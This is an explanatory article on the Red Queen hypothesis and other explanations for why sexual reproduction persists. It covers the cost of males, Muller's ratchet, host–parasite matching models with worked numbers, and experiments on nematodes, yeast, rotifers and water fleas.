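# Parasites and the Evolution of Sex: The Red Queen Hypothesis

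## Why sex is a puzzle and how parasites might explain it

The Red Queen hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why so many organisms reproduce sexually when they could multiply faster without sex. It holds that parasites evolve to infect the most common kinds of host. Sexual reproduction produces varied offspring, and those of uncommon kinds escape part of the damage. Biologists have argued over the idea since the late 1970s. *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex* (Otto, 2009) describes the wider puzzle that most eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi) engage in sex at least occasionally, despite its several costs.

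### Basic terms

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and takes what it needs at the host's expense. In this literature, parasites include disease-causing bacteria, viruses and fungi as well as worms and lice. Virulence is the fitness a host loses to infection, through death, sterility or fewer offspring.

Genes come in variants called alleles, and an individual's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, recombination reshuffles its alleles into new combinations without creating new alleles. A mother with two different alleles at each of ten independently inherited genes can produce eggs with 2^10, or 1,024, different combinations. If the father has the same two alleles at each gene, their offspring can have 3^10, or 59,049, different genotypes.

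Outcrossing is mating between different individuals. In self-fertilisation, or selfing, one individual supplies both egg and sperm. Selfing still involves recombination, but a line that selfs repeatedly gradually loses the genetic differences that recombination reshuffles. In parthenogenesis, females reproduce from unfertilised eggs. In the simplest case, their daughters have the mother's genotype apart from new mutations, and a lineage of these nearly identical individuals is called a clone.

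### The cost of males

In *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex*, the biologist Curtis Lively (2009) introduces the problem with a population of 100 asexual females, 50 sexual females and 50 males. If every female has two offspring, the next generation contains 200 asexual individuals but only 100 sexual ones. The sexual females are just as fertile as the asexual ones, but half of their offspring are sons, which do not bear young. This reduces the growth rate of a sexual lineage by up to half, a loss known as the cost of males.

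The loss compounds over generations. If an asexual female leaves two daughters for every one that a sexual female leaves, the ratio of asexual to sexual females doubles each generation. If a clone starts at 1% of females, the ratio is 1 to 99. After five generations it is 32 to 99, so the clone makes up about 24% of females. After ten it is 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. In general, a clone that starts with a share p of females has a share of 2^t p / (1 − p + 2^t p) after t generations.

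Lively also estimates that the descendants of one asexual female would replace a sexual population of a million in fewer than 50 generations. The clone doubles relative to the sexual population each generation, so it would equal the sexuals in number after about twenty generations, and about twenty more would reduce the sexuals to a single individual. Whatever protects sex therefore has to work within tens of generations.

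When the British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith set out the argument in 1971, he assumed that sexual and asexual females were equally fecund and equally likely to survive, as *Why Sex?* (Lively, 2024) explains. The clone's twofold advantage also requires that half of the sexual offspring be male and that fathers contribute only genes. If sexual females made only a quarter of their offspring male, the clone's advantage would be 4/3 per generation instead of 2, and a clone starting at 1% would reach only about 15% after ten generations. If a father's help doubled the number of young that survived, and asexual mothers had no such help, the clone would have no advantage.

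The cost of sex also depends on life history. Lively (2011) calculated that it approaches two-fold in populations where births greatly outnumber deaths. In populations of steady size whose members breed repeatedly, the cost per time step can be much less, because each season's births replace only a small part of the population. Two-fold is therefore the upper end of the range. Biologists have tried to measure the actual cost in New Zealand mud snails, a species with both sexual and clonal females.

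Besides the cost of males, *Let's talk about sex*, a survey of explanations for sex in eukaryotes, lists the risks of mating, sexually transmitted disease, and the break-up of gene combinations that had worked well. The American biologist George Williams instead described the disadvantage of sex as a "cost of meiosis", because a mother who outcrosses passes on only half of her genes to each offspring, while one who reproduces alone passes on all of them. This should not be added to the cost of males, because the two apply to different cases. *Why Sex?* assigns Williams's cost to an allele for selfing that spreads among hermaphrodites, and the cost of males to a clone that invades a population with separate sexes. Most of the work on parasites concerns only the second case.

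Biologists had discussed the consequences of sex since Darwin, but *On Recognising the Paradox of Sex* (2016) describes the doubled growth rate of asexual mutants as a paradox that earlier discussions had overlooked. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the conventional view, present even in the work of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, was that sex existed because it was good for the population. He came to the problem of sex through his criticism of another biologist, V. C. Wynne-Edwards, for explaining animal behaviour by its benefit to the group. Keeping sex might help a population in the long run, but that does not stop an asexual clone from doubling within it now.

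### Two hypotheses with one name

The name "Red Queen" comes from work on extinction. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, published "A New Evolutionary Law", which used the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017) reports that he had wanted to show that extinction becomes more likely as a group ages, but found that it does not. In a later paper, *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen wrote that within almost every ecologically uniform group for which he had data, the probability of extinction had stayed constant as lineages aged, within the error of observation, though it differed from group to group.

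To explain this, Van Valen proposed that a species never gains a lasting advantage because the species around it keep evolving too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) calls Van Valen's law controversial and notes doubts about the fossil evidence. *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction* (Nautilus, 2025) describes a University of Zurich study of sharks and rays. The researchers modelled data from 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years and found that younger species were more likely to die out. None of this counts for or against the argument about sex, because Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis concerns the survival of whole species over millions of years, while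 the argument about sex concerns the success of genotypes within one population over tens of generations.

That second argument took shape over about seven years. In 1975 the British evolutionary theorist William Hamilton reviewed two new books on sex and was dissatisfied with both. He suggested looking for the necessary environmental change in fluctuations "generated by life itself". He later wrote, in a memoir quoted in Lively's *The Ecological Hypotheses* (2024), that he had not yet thought of parasites in particular. Jaenike's four-page paper *A hypothesis to account for the maintenance of sex within populations* (1978) appeared three years after the review in *Evolutionary Theory*, the journal that Van Valen had founded and opened with his own law. Lively (2009) names Jaenike, Hamilton, Lloyd and Bell among those who used coevolution with parasites to explain why sex persists.

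Hamilton (1980), in *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite*, modelled the idea mathematically. He reasoned that short-lived, fast-evolving parasites could be a general enough pressure to explain sex wherever it exists, provided that they harm different host genotypes to different degrees. His models represented the parasites' overall effect by making each host genotype's fitness depend on how common it was, without tracking individual parasites. When that dependence was strong enough, the genotypes rose and fell in cycles, and in some of these cycles a sexual species had higher long-term geometric mean fitness than any single clone or mixture of clones.

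The geometric mean matters because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one very bad generation can undo several good ones. *The Ecological Hypotheses* illustrates this with two gardens' harvests over five years. A single-variety crop yields 350, 400, 300, 100 and 50, and a mixed crop yields 250, 250, 200, 200 and 200. The single variety has the higher ordinary average (240 against 220) but the lower geometric mean (184 against 219). A clone that thrives until parasites catch up with it resembles the single-variety crop.

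Graham Bell first applied the name to the argument about sex in *The Masterpiece of Nature* (1982), using it for cycles of host and parasite genotypes within populations. The review *Parasites and sex* (1992) still called the argument "one version" of the Red Queen hypothesis. Brockhurst and colleagues observe that many evolutionary biologists now associate the phrase mainly with this argument. To avoid confusion, the claim about extinction is best called Van Valen's hypothesis.

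Red Queen coevolution within a population can take more than one form. In an arms race, which Brockhurst and colleagues call the escalating mode, hosts become increasingly resistant and parasites increasingly infectious. In the fluctuating mode, which is the one that matters for sex, resistance need not increase overall, because old genotypes are favoured again once the parasites that could infect them have become scarce. Evidence of an arms race therefore does not show that rare genotypes have an advantage.

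### The argument in five premises

Suppose a clone appears in a sexual population. It spreads because it makes no males, and its genotype becomes the most common. A parasite strain that can infect this genotype now meets susceptible hosts more often than any other strain does, so it leaves more descendants, and infections accumulate in the clone. If the infections do enough harm, the clone stops spreading.

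Lively simulated the process in a model in which an uninfected female has three offspring and an infected one has one. Without parasites, the clone soon eliminated the sexual population. In one run with parasites, they drove the clone extinct. In another, the clone persisted, rising when it was rare and falling after it became common. While the clone is rare, it can be less infected than the sexual hosts, and parasites then select against sex because they respond to common genotypes, whether sexual or clonal.

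For this process to explain sex in nature, five things have to be true.

1. Parasites are common and harmful. A parasite that few hosts meet, or that barely reduces their reproduction, cannot offset a large cost.

2. Infection depends on genotype. Each parasite strain must be able to infect some host genotypes and not others. If every strain could infect every host, Lively writes, the hypothesis would be false, since being rare would give no protection.

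3. Parasites adapt to common genotypes after a delay. The delay keeps the cycle going, because the most abundant strains are those suited to the hosts of some generations ago. In Lively's simulations the parasite genotype trailed its matching host genotype by about a quarter of a cycle.

4. Sex produces rare genotypes. Reshuffling has to yield offspring that are uncommon at the particular genes on which infection depends. Variety elsewhere in the genome does not help, and recombination can also rebuild a common genotype out of two rare ones.

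5. The gain exceeds the cost of sex. Over the long run, sexual females must lose so much less to parasites than clonal females do that the difference makes up for their sons and for the other expenses of mating.

The fifth condition is demanding. Let v be the share of her offspring that an infected female loses, C the share of clonal females that carry the parasite, and S the share of sexual females that do. With the full cost of males, the two sides break even when 1 − vC = ½(1 − vS). In Lively's simulation, v is two thirds. If no sexual female carries the parasite, 75% of clonal females must carry it for sex to break even. If a quarter of sexual females carry it, the figure rises to 87.5%, and if half do, every clonal female must be infected. If infected females lose less than half of their offspring, parasites cannot offset the full cost of males, because even a fully infected clone would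 outgrow an uninfected sexual population. If the cost of males were smaller, these thresholds would be lower.

Even if parasites are common and harmful, infection depends on genotype, and parasites adapt to common hosts, these facts are not enough to explain sex. They favor rare genotypes, but a rare clone benefits as much as a rare sexual genotype does, without producing males. *The Ecological Hypotheses* raises this difficulty for every theory in which the benefit comes from rarity. If mutation keeps turning sexual females into founders of new clones, the clones may in time become so diverse that together they can replace the sexual population. To persist, the sexual population needs an advantage over all these clones together that is large enough to offset the production of males. Parasites would have to provide all of that advantage unless another benefit of sex, such as the removal of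 harmful mutations, provides part of it.

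## Other explanations of sex

Biologists have proposed several other benefits that might explain why sex persists. *The Red Queen*, a set of course notes by Bolker from 2005, sorts them using a scheme by the evolutionary geneticist Alexey Kondrashov. The scheme classifies each benefit by whether it comes from dealing with harmful mutations or from a varied environment, and by whether it depends on chance. The Red Queen hypothesis is an environmental explanation that does not depend on chance. Most of the experiments concern another idea, that sex helps populations adapt faster.

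### Clearing harmful mutations

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and a clonal mother passes on all of hers, along with any new ones. In 1964 the American geneticist Hermann Muller argued that harmful mutations therefore build up in clones in steps that cannot be undone, a process now called Muller's ratchet.

Suppose five females in a clonal population carry no harmful mutations, and each leaves one mutation-free daughter on average. If the number of such daughters varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), a given female leaves none with probability e^(−1), or 37%. All five leave none with probability e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Sooner or later this happens, and the best females left carry one harmful mutation each. Unless a rare new mutation exactly reverses the damage, their descendants will all carry at least one too. Chance can then eliminate the females with only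 one mutation in the same way.

Sexual parents who each carry a harmful allele can have offspring with none. Suppose a mother has one harmful allele and a father has one at a different, independently inherited gene. Each parent passes on the normal copy half of the time, so a quarter of their offspring inherit neither harmful allele.

The ratchet turns quickly only if the class with the fewest mutations is small. In the standard model, each offspring acquires U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s. In a population of N, the mutation-free class settles at about N e^(−U/s) individuals. If U is 0.5 and s is 0.1, that is about 7 individuals in a population of 1,000 but about 6,700 in a population of a million, where chance is very unlikely to eliminate them all. According to Bolker, the ratchet probably works only in populations of 10 to 100, though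 the formula gives a higher limit when mutations are frequent and mild.

Even a little outcrossing could also slow the ratchet. *On the potential for extinction by Muller's Ratchet in Caenorhabditis elegans* analyses the risk that the ratchet will drive extinct a nematode worm that mostly fertilises itself. It assumes that the worms never outcross, although wild populations do so at a low rate. The paper bases this assumption on evidence that the offspring of such crosses do poorly.

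Kondrashov's argument works best in large populations and does not depend on chance. It requires harmful mutations to do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. For example, if two mutations each reduce survival by 10% and act independently, together they reduce it by 19%. The argument requires a larger combined reduction, such as 40%.

Suppose a parent with one of these mutations mates with a parent that has the other, in a species with a single copy of each gene. If the genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring have no mutation, half have one and a quarter have both. Their average survival is 85%, compared with 90% for the same parents' clonal offspring, who all have one mutation. Sex therefore lowers average survival, but many of the offspring that die have both mutations, so the sexual survivors carry 0.88 mutations on average, compared with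 one for the clonal survivors.

How mutations interact determines which combinations sex can reshuffle. If mutations are especially damaging together, selection removes individuals with many of them and leaves a surplus with a middling number. Sex then redistributes the mutations, so some offspring have very few. If mutations acted independently, selection in a large population would not create this surplus, and reshuffling would have no effect.

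Kondrashov's argument also requires a high mutation rate. In the standard model, a large clonal population at equilibrium has an average fitness of e^(−U) relative to an individual with no harmful mutations, where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring. Even if sex removed every harmful mutation, it could make up for a twofold cost only if e^(−U) were one half or less, which requires U to be at least 0.69. Bolker describes the evidence for the argument from natural populations as equivocal.

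The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is useful for testing whether sex helps clear harmful mutations, because its hermaphrodites can either fertilise themselves (selfing) or mate with males (outcrossing). Morran, Parmenter and Phillips (2009), in *Mutation Load and Rapid Adaptation Favor Outcrossing Over Self-Fertilization*, compared worms genetically altered to reproduce only by selfing or only by outcrossing. They gave some populations a mutagen every other generation, which raised the mutation rate to about four times its natural level. The University of Oregon's *Why sex with a partner is better* (2009) reports that the team followed 60 populations for 50 generations. The selfing populations accumulated far more harmful mutations, and slight increases in the mutation rate overwhelmed their ability to remove them.

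This is good evidence that outcrossing helps to clear mutations, but only indirect evidence about clones. Selfing, unlike clonal reproduction, often gives offspring two copies of a harmful allele when the parent had only one, and this exposes the allele to selection. Worms that could either self or outcross also responded less strongly. Parée and Teotónio, in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, describe the increase in outcrossing after exposure to a mutagen as modest and temporary.

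In *Selective pressures that drive the evolution and maintenance of outcrossing*, Morran (2009) found that worms exposed to at least fifty times the natural mutation rate ended up fitter than worms exposed to much lower rates. He suggested that some of the extra mutations had compensated for the damage done by others.

### Faster adaptation

R. A. Fisher and Muller both argued that sex speeds up adaptation by bringing helpful mutations together. Suppose that one clone gains a helpful mutation A and another gains B. A clone with both can arise only if B occurs again in the first clone or A occurs again in the second. If the first clone has 1,000 members and B occurs once in a million births, the expected wait is about 1,000 generations. Meanwhile the two clones compete, and one may eliminate the other along with its helpful mutation. In a sexual population, a carrier of A can mate with a carrier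 of B and have offspring with both.

In 1966, William Hill and Alan Robertson described a more general problem, now called Hill–Robertson interference, in which selection on one gene hampers selection on others that are inherited with it. In any finite population, chance puts some good alleles together, some bad alleles together, and some good alleles with bad ones. Selection quickly spreads the best combinations and removes the worst. The mixed combinations last longest, and the bad alleles in them keep the good ones from spreading freely. Sex breaks up these combinations, and an allele that promotes sex can then spread along with the good combinations it helps create.

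Sex reshuffles alleles, which can help by bringing good ones together. If the good alleles were already together, however, reshuffling would separate them and make selection less effective.

McDonald, Rice and Desai observed interference in yeast, in a 2016 experiment that Parée and Teotónio review. They kept six sexual and twelve asexual populations, each with an effective size of around 100,000 cells, for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations and adapted faster. The researchers sequenced four populations of each kind and found that in the asexual populations, groups of mutations rose and fell in frequency together. Some harmful mutations spread to every cell because they shared a genome with a helpful one. In the sexual populations, mutations rose and fell largely independently, and the researchers found no harmful mutation that had spread to every cell.

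Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, also used yeast, and tried to distinguish sex's role in removing harmful mutations from its role in accumulating beneficial ones. Over 300 generations, they compared asexual populations with populations that had eleven rounds of sex, in both stressful and mild conditions. Sex helped the yeast adapt to the stressful conditions but made no difference in the mild ones. A higher mutation rate hindered asexual populations under stress, as expected from interference between mutations.

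The good alleles that sex combines may already be present in the population. *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review of yeast experiments, concludes that such existing variants respond to selection before new mutations do. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* describes a 2017 experiment in which sex sped up the earliest stage of adaptation by joining good alleles of different genes. The paper suggests that clearing harmful mutations may matter more later.

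Sex may not spread within a population even if sexual populations adapt faster than asexual ones. *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments* (Becks and Agrawal, 2012) tested whether it spreads during adaptation in the rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus*, a microscopic aquatic animal that usually reproduces clonally but switches to sex when crowded. Some genotypes switch more readily than others, so the rate of sex can evolve. Becks and Agrawal kept 20 populations of several thousand animals each. They moved ten to an environment with different food and salinity and left the other ten where they were.

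Over about 45 asexual generations, the rate of sex in the moved populations rose while they were adapting quickly and then fell again. At the peak, the naturally occurring sexual offspring in these populations were 30% to 50% fitter than the clonal offspring. The researchers then induced sex in a random sample of animals to isolate the effect of reshuffling. In the adapting populations, reshuffling reduced the average fitness of offspring by about 20% but made the offspring more varied, and the best tenth of the sexual offspring were fitter than the best tenth of the clonal ones. In the populations that had not moved, it reduced average fitness by about 30% in one environment and 45% in the other, and the best sexual offspring were less fit than the best clonal ones.

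Sex therefore spread because it occasionally produced very good genotypes, which carried the alleles for sex with them. However, Becks and Agrawal measured fitness in animals reared individually with fresh food. *Patterns and dynamics of rapid local adaptation and sex* points out that the populations were dense and grew slowly, so the measurements may not reflect success under those conditions.

A more serious problem for this explanation is that a little sex seems to provide much of the benefit. Parée and Teotónio cite a yeast experiment in which populations adapted equally well whether they had sex every 40 generations or every 120. In a green alga, two rounds of sex led to better adaptation than one, but a third added nothing. A lineage that reproduced clonally most of the time could gain much of the benefit of sex while avoiding most of its disadvantages. Faster adaptation therefore explains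 occasional sex better than it explains species that reproduce only sexually.

### Varied offspring in a varied environment

Two older explanations concern the offspring's environment. In the first, the lottery model, conditions change unpredictably, and in some years certain genotypes leave few or no survivors. A clone is like many copies of the same lottery ticket. A sexual mother's varied offspring are more likely to include some that suit the coming conditions, and avoiding a disastrous generation raises her lineage's geometric mean fitness. Fitness must vary greatly between years for this to favor sex, because a clone that does only slightly worse in bad years will still outcompete sexual lineages.

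The "tangled bank" model, named after a phrase of Darwin's, explains sex by competition where places or resources differ. If genotypes use slightly different resources, identical sisters compete most intensely with one another. Varied offspring can divide the available resources, and those with rare genotypes face the least competition. The model requires a crowded habitat with enough different niches. As in the parasite hypothesis, a diverse set of clones could gain the same advantage, in this case by filling all the niches.

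In *Higher rates of sex evolve in spatially heterogeneous environments*, Becks and Agrawal (2010) tested a related idea, again with rotifers. When animals move between habitats, they bring combinations of alleles that suited the place they left. Sex can break up these combinations and add the useful alleles to locally adapted genotypes. The researchers divided each population into two parts, gave them food of either the same or different quality, and moved some animals between them every week.

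Late in the experiment, about 15% of eggs came from sex in the populations with two kinds of food, compared with about 7% in those with one. Sex might just have been disappearing more slowly with two foods, so Becks and Agrawal mixed all the populations together after 14 weeks and started again. Six weeks later the tendency to reproduce sexually had fallen in the populations with one food but risen in those with two, which showed that the benefits of sex outweighed its disadvantages in the varied environment, at least at a low rate of sex.

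Tenfold larger populations gave the same result, which counts against explanations that depend on chance, including Hill–Robertson interference. But the experiment does not directly support the lottery or the tangled bank, because the researchers did not design it to identify the mechanism. Overall, the rate of sex also fell below that of animals recently hatched from eggs collected in the wild. Becks and Agrawal suggest that natural habitats may favour more sex because they are more varied, or for other reasons such as parasites.

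In another yeast experiment by Gray and Goddard, described in *Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization*, populations lived in two environments with different amounts of migration. Only sexual populations with migration adapted to both environments at once. This again shows that sex benefits populations, but not that sexual individuals would outcompete clonal ones.

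### Slow benefits and fast clones

A benefit that takes hundreds of generations to appear may come too late to stop a clone with a twofold advantage. Suppose that every second daughter in such a clone acquires a new harmful mutation, and that each mutation reduces fitness by 2%. After ten generations the average female has gained at most five mutations and lost about 10% of her fitness, so the clone still has a 1.8-fold advantage. To lose half its fitness, the clone would have to gain about 35 mutations, which would take around 70 generations even if selection removed none of them. By then the sexual population could be gone. *The advantage of sex*, a 2022 modelling study, also concludes that harmful mutations have accumulated too slowly in experiments to offset a clone's twofold advantage by themselves.

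Natural selection can spread a pattern of recombination that is bad for the population. Parée and Teotónio summarise an experiment in which Parée and colleagues (2025) studied a mutant nematode allele that moves recombination towards the middle of each chromosome. Populations with the mutant adapted less well, but selection still favoured the allele because it increased recombination close to itself and spread along with the good combinations this produced. Selection on the allele was stronger in smaller populations, as Hill–Robertson interference predicts. By the same logic, selection can eliminate a pattern of recombination that is good for the population.

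The slow benefits of sex can still matter where clones rarely arise. Bolker notes that mammals and birds seem unable to switch to asexual reproduction. Among such animals, species that cannot produce clones may outlast those that can, though this does not explain why their ancestors lost the ability. The long-term harm of asexual reproduction is also not always fatal. *Disentangling the Benefits of Sex* cites the bdelloid rotifers, which have evolved without sex for several million years.

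### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in where they predict that sex should do best, and in what else researchers should find there.

| Explanation | Where sex should do best | Distinctive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites | Where parasites are common and harmful | Common genotypes become more infected after a delay, and sex loses its advantage without parasites |
| Muller's ratchet | In small populations | Older clones carry more harmful mutations, whether or not they are common |
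| Kondrashov's argument | In large populations with high mutation rates | Harmful mutations do more damage together than separately |
| Faster adaptation | Where populations are still adapting | The rate of sex falls once adaptation slows |
| Lottery | Where conditions change unpredictably | Varied families lose less in bad years, even without parasites |
| Tangled bank | In crowded places with varied resources | Mixed groups outproduce uniform ones, even without parasites |

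The tangled bank and the Red Queen hypothesis both predict that rare genotypes do better, so evidence of a rare-genotype advantage cannot distinguish them unless researchers also measure infection or remove the parasites. Parasites can also be part of the environment to which a host is adapting. In the nematode experiments of Morran and colleagues, outcrossing helped the worms adapt to a bacterium that eats them from the inside, but this does not show that the bacterium favoured rare genotypes. Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, raise a similar doubt about experiments with coevolving parasites, where outcrossing may have helped by reducing Hill–Robertson interference.

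### Combining the explanations

Pluralists argue that biologists need not choose a single explanation. West, Lively and Read proposed a pluralist approach in 1999, and Neiman, Lively and Meirmans returned to it in 2017. Part of its appeal is that two independent benefits that each raise the relative fitness of sexual offspring by 41% would together offset a twofold cost, although neither would be enough alone.

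A second benefit of sex also means that parasites can maintain it under less demanding conditions. With the losses in Lively's simulation and no infected sexual females, sexual and clonal females had equal fitness when C, the infected share of clonal females, was 75%. If clearing mutations, or some other benefit, raises the fitness of sexual offspring by 40%, the condition becomes 1 − ⅔C = ½ × 1.4, and the threshold falls to 45%. In some models, parasites and mutations also strengthen each other's effects.

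*The advantage of sex* applies this approach to random changes in the environment. In its model, sex could take over a population under milder fluctuations if rare genotypes had an advantage or if the reproductive disadvantage of sex were less than twofold. That disadvantage may well be smaller in a crowded population, where a clone's extra offspring compete with one another for limited space or food.

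The objection to pluralism is that a combined explanation is harder to refute. Suppose that biologists find only 20% of clonal females infected in the example above. Parasites alone would then fall far short of offsetting the cost of sex, but a pluralist could reply that another benefit raises the fitness of sexual offspring by 73%, exactly enough to make up the difference. If nobody measures that other benefit, a pluralist can give the same kind of reply for any level of infection. Researchers can test pluralism by measuring the cost of sex, the damage from parasites and the other benefits separately in the same population, then checking whether the benefits together offset the cost.

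## Selection by parasites against common genotypes

In negative frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness falls as the type becomes more common. The Red Queen hypothesis requires parasites to impose this kind of selection. It can keep many genotypes in a population, but other processes can too, so variety alone is weak evidence that parasites are responsible.

### Effects that look similar

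Heterozygote advantage can also preserve variety. It occurs when individuals with two different alleles of a gene (heterozygotes) are fitter than those with two copies of the same allele (homozygotes). Bento, Routtu and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of resistance and matching-allele interactions of a host-parasite system*, list it separately from negative frequency-dependent selection among the processes that may drive hosts and parasites to evolve. Suppose heterozygotes have a fitness of 1 and both kinds of homozygote have a fitness of 0.8. Both alleles then persist, each at 50%. A rare allele does well because nearly all of its copies are in heterozygotes, but each genotype's fitness stays the same however common it is. A clone of heterozygotes would therefore keep its full advantage even after taking over the population. When two heterozygotes mate, half of their offspring are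 homozygotes, so heterozygote advantage by itself favours clones over sex.

Crowding also lowers fitness as numbers rise, but it affects every genotype alike. *Causation without correlation* (Lively, Xu and Ben-Ami, 2021) simulates clonal hosts using separate formulas for crowding and infection. An uninfected host leaves b/(1 + aN) offspring, where b is the number of offspring without competition, a is the sensitivity to crowding and N is the total number of hosts across all clones. If b is 10 and a is 0.0001, each uninfected host leaves about 1.8 offspring in a population of 45,000 and exactly one in a population of 90,000.

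The risk of infection in the same model is 1 − e^(−βI/N), where I is the number of hosts of the same genotype that carried the parasite in the previous generation, N is the total number of hosts, and β is the number of parasite eggs or spores from each infection that reach a host. If β is 15 and population size is steady, a clone whose infected members made up 10% of all hosts has a 78% risk of infection in the next generation. If they made up 1%, the risk is 14%. Common clones therefore tend to face a higher risk than rare ones.

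The early stages of an arms race can look like an advantage of rarity, because a new resistance allele is rare when it starts to spread. However, the allele keeps its advantage once it is common, until parasites evolve to overcome it. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase" mode, in which hosts evolve away from the forms that parasites can exploit, and the parasites evolve to follow them. In both cases, new variants sweep through the population and reduce its genetic variation. To show negative frequency-dependent selection, researchers need evidence that a genotype loses fitness after becoming common or regains it after becoming rare.

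### A worked cycle

In the matching-alleles model, a parasite infects only hosts whose genotype it matches. The simplest version has two host types, A and B, and one parasite type for each. Let x be A's share of the hosts and y the share of parasites that match A. Every host meets one parasite, so an A host becomes infected with probability y. Infection reduces a host's fitness by a fraction s. A's average fitness is therefore 1 − sy, and B's is 1 − s(1 − y).

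A parasite loses a fraction t of its fitness when it meets a host that it does not match. The parasite that matches A therefore has an average fitness of 1 − t(1 − x), and the one that matches B has 1 − tx. To find the next generation's shares, multiply each type's share by its fitness and divide by the total:

x′ = x(1 − sy) / [x(1 − sy) + (1 − x)(1 − s(1 − y))]

y′ = y(1 − t(1 − x)) / [y(1 − t(1 − x)) + (1 − y)(1 − tx)]

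Suppose s and t are both 0.5, 80% of hosts are A, and the two parasites are equally common. Both hosts have a fitness of 0.75 at first, so x stays at 0.80. The parasite that matches A has a fitness of 0.9, against 0.6 for the other, so y rises to 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. Now A's fitness is 0.70 and B's is 0.80, and in the next generation x falls to 0.78 while y rises to 0.69.

| Generation | A's share of hosts (x) | Share of parasites that match A (y) | Fitness of A | Fitness of B |
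|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The parasites that match A peak in generation 6, when A has already fallen to 43% of the hosts. A keeps falling, to 10%, because most parasites still match it. In generation 8, for example, A makes up less than a quarter of the hosts but has a fitness of only 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the common type. A recovers only once fewer than half of the parasites match it. The matching parasites keep declining until generation 18, and with almost none of them left, A climbs to 96%, well above its starting share.

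The parasites therefore lag behind the hosts by about six generations in a cycle of about 25, which is close to the quarter-cycle delay in Lively's simulations. Each swing in this version is also larger than the one before. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate a type while it was rare, and the cycle would stop unless mutation or migration restored it. Lively and colleagues added occasional migrants to their simulation mainly to restore lost parasite types.

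Without the delay there would be no cycle. If y always equalled x, A's share would fall from 0.80 to 0.73, 0.66 and 0.61, and then settle at 0.50 without overshooting. *Evaluating the maintenance of disease-associated variation at the blood group-related gene B4galnt2*, a modelling study of house mice, similarly found that when the amount of pathogen depended on the current share of susceptible hosts, the population quickly reached an equilibrium that lasted for 10,000 generations. *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* instead includes a delay in its model, making a host's risk of infection depend on how common its resistance allele was a given number of generations earlier.

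The length of the cycle depends on s and t. When both types are close to 50%, a cycle takes about 20 generations if s and t are 0.5, but about 120 if they are 0.1. A clone with a twofold advantage can take over a population in far fewer than 120 generations, so mild parasites may respond too slowly to stop it.

### Parasites that can infect every host

The cycle above depends on the assumption, stated by Bento and colleagues, that no parasite can infect all hosts and no host can resist all parasites. The gene-for-gene model drops the first part of this assumption. In its simplest form, hosts are resistant or susceptible. A narrow parasite strain infects only susceptible hosts, and a broad strain infects both.

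If a wider host range carries no disadvantage, the broad strain does as well as the narrow strain on hosts that both can infect, and better on hosts that resist the narrow strain. The broad strain therefore replaces the narrow one, and having a rare genotype no longer protects a host.

Both parasite strains can persist when resistance and a broad host range each reduce fitness. Suppose that infection reduces a host's fitness by 0.5 and resistance reduces it by 0.1. Suppose also that the broad strain loses 0.1 of its fitness on all hosts, while the narrow strain loses 0.5 on resistant hosts only. The broad strain then spreads whenever more than 20% of hosts are resistant, since the narrow strain's average loss is then greater than 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Resistance spreads whenever fewer than 80% of parasites are broad, since hosts then gain more from avoiding infection by the narrow strain than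 they lose through resistance. The frequencies of resistant hosts and broad parasites can cycle around these two values.

These cycles favor sex less than those in the matching-alleles model do, because a susceptible host catches whichever strain it meets, whether the host's genotype makes up 1% or 99% of the population. Susceptible hosts increase again only when the broad strain is so common that resistance lowers fitness without preventing infection. A mother who produced a few susceptible offspring in a resistant population would spare them that loss of fitness, but not infection.

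The same two species can shift from one kind of coevolution to another. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that attacks it. For a long time, the bacteria became more resistant and the virus more infectious. As resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness, overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising, and both species instead fluctuated between types that resisted or infected particular opponents. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the fluctuations appeared from the start.

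### The genetics of matching in water fleas

Some of the best evidence for matching comes from *Daphnia magna*, a water flea that reproduces clonally most of the time and sexually under certain conditions. While feeding, it swallows spores of the parasitic bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*. The spores of most known strains attach to the wall of the foregut and enter the body from there. According to *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*, infection quickly sterilises the animal and kills it within 30 to 60 days, so s is much closer to 1 than to the 0.5 used in the worked example.

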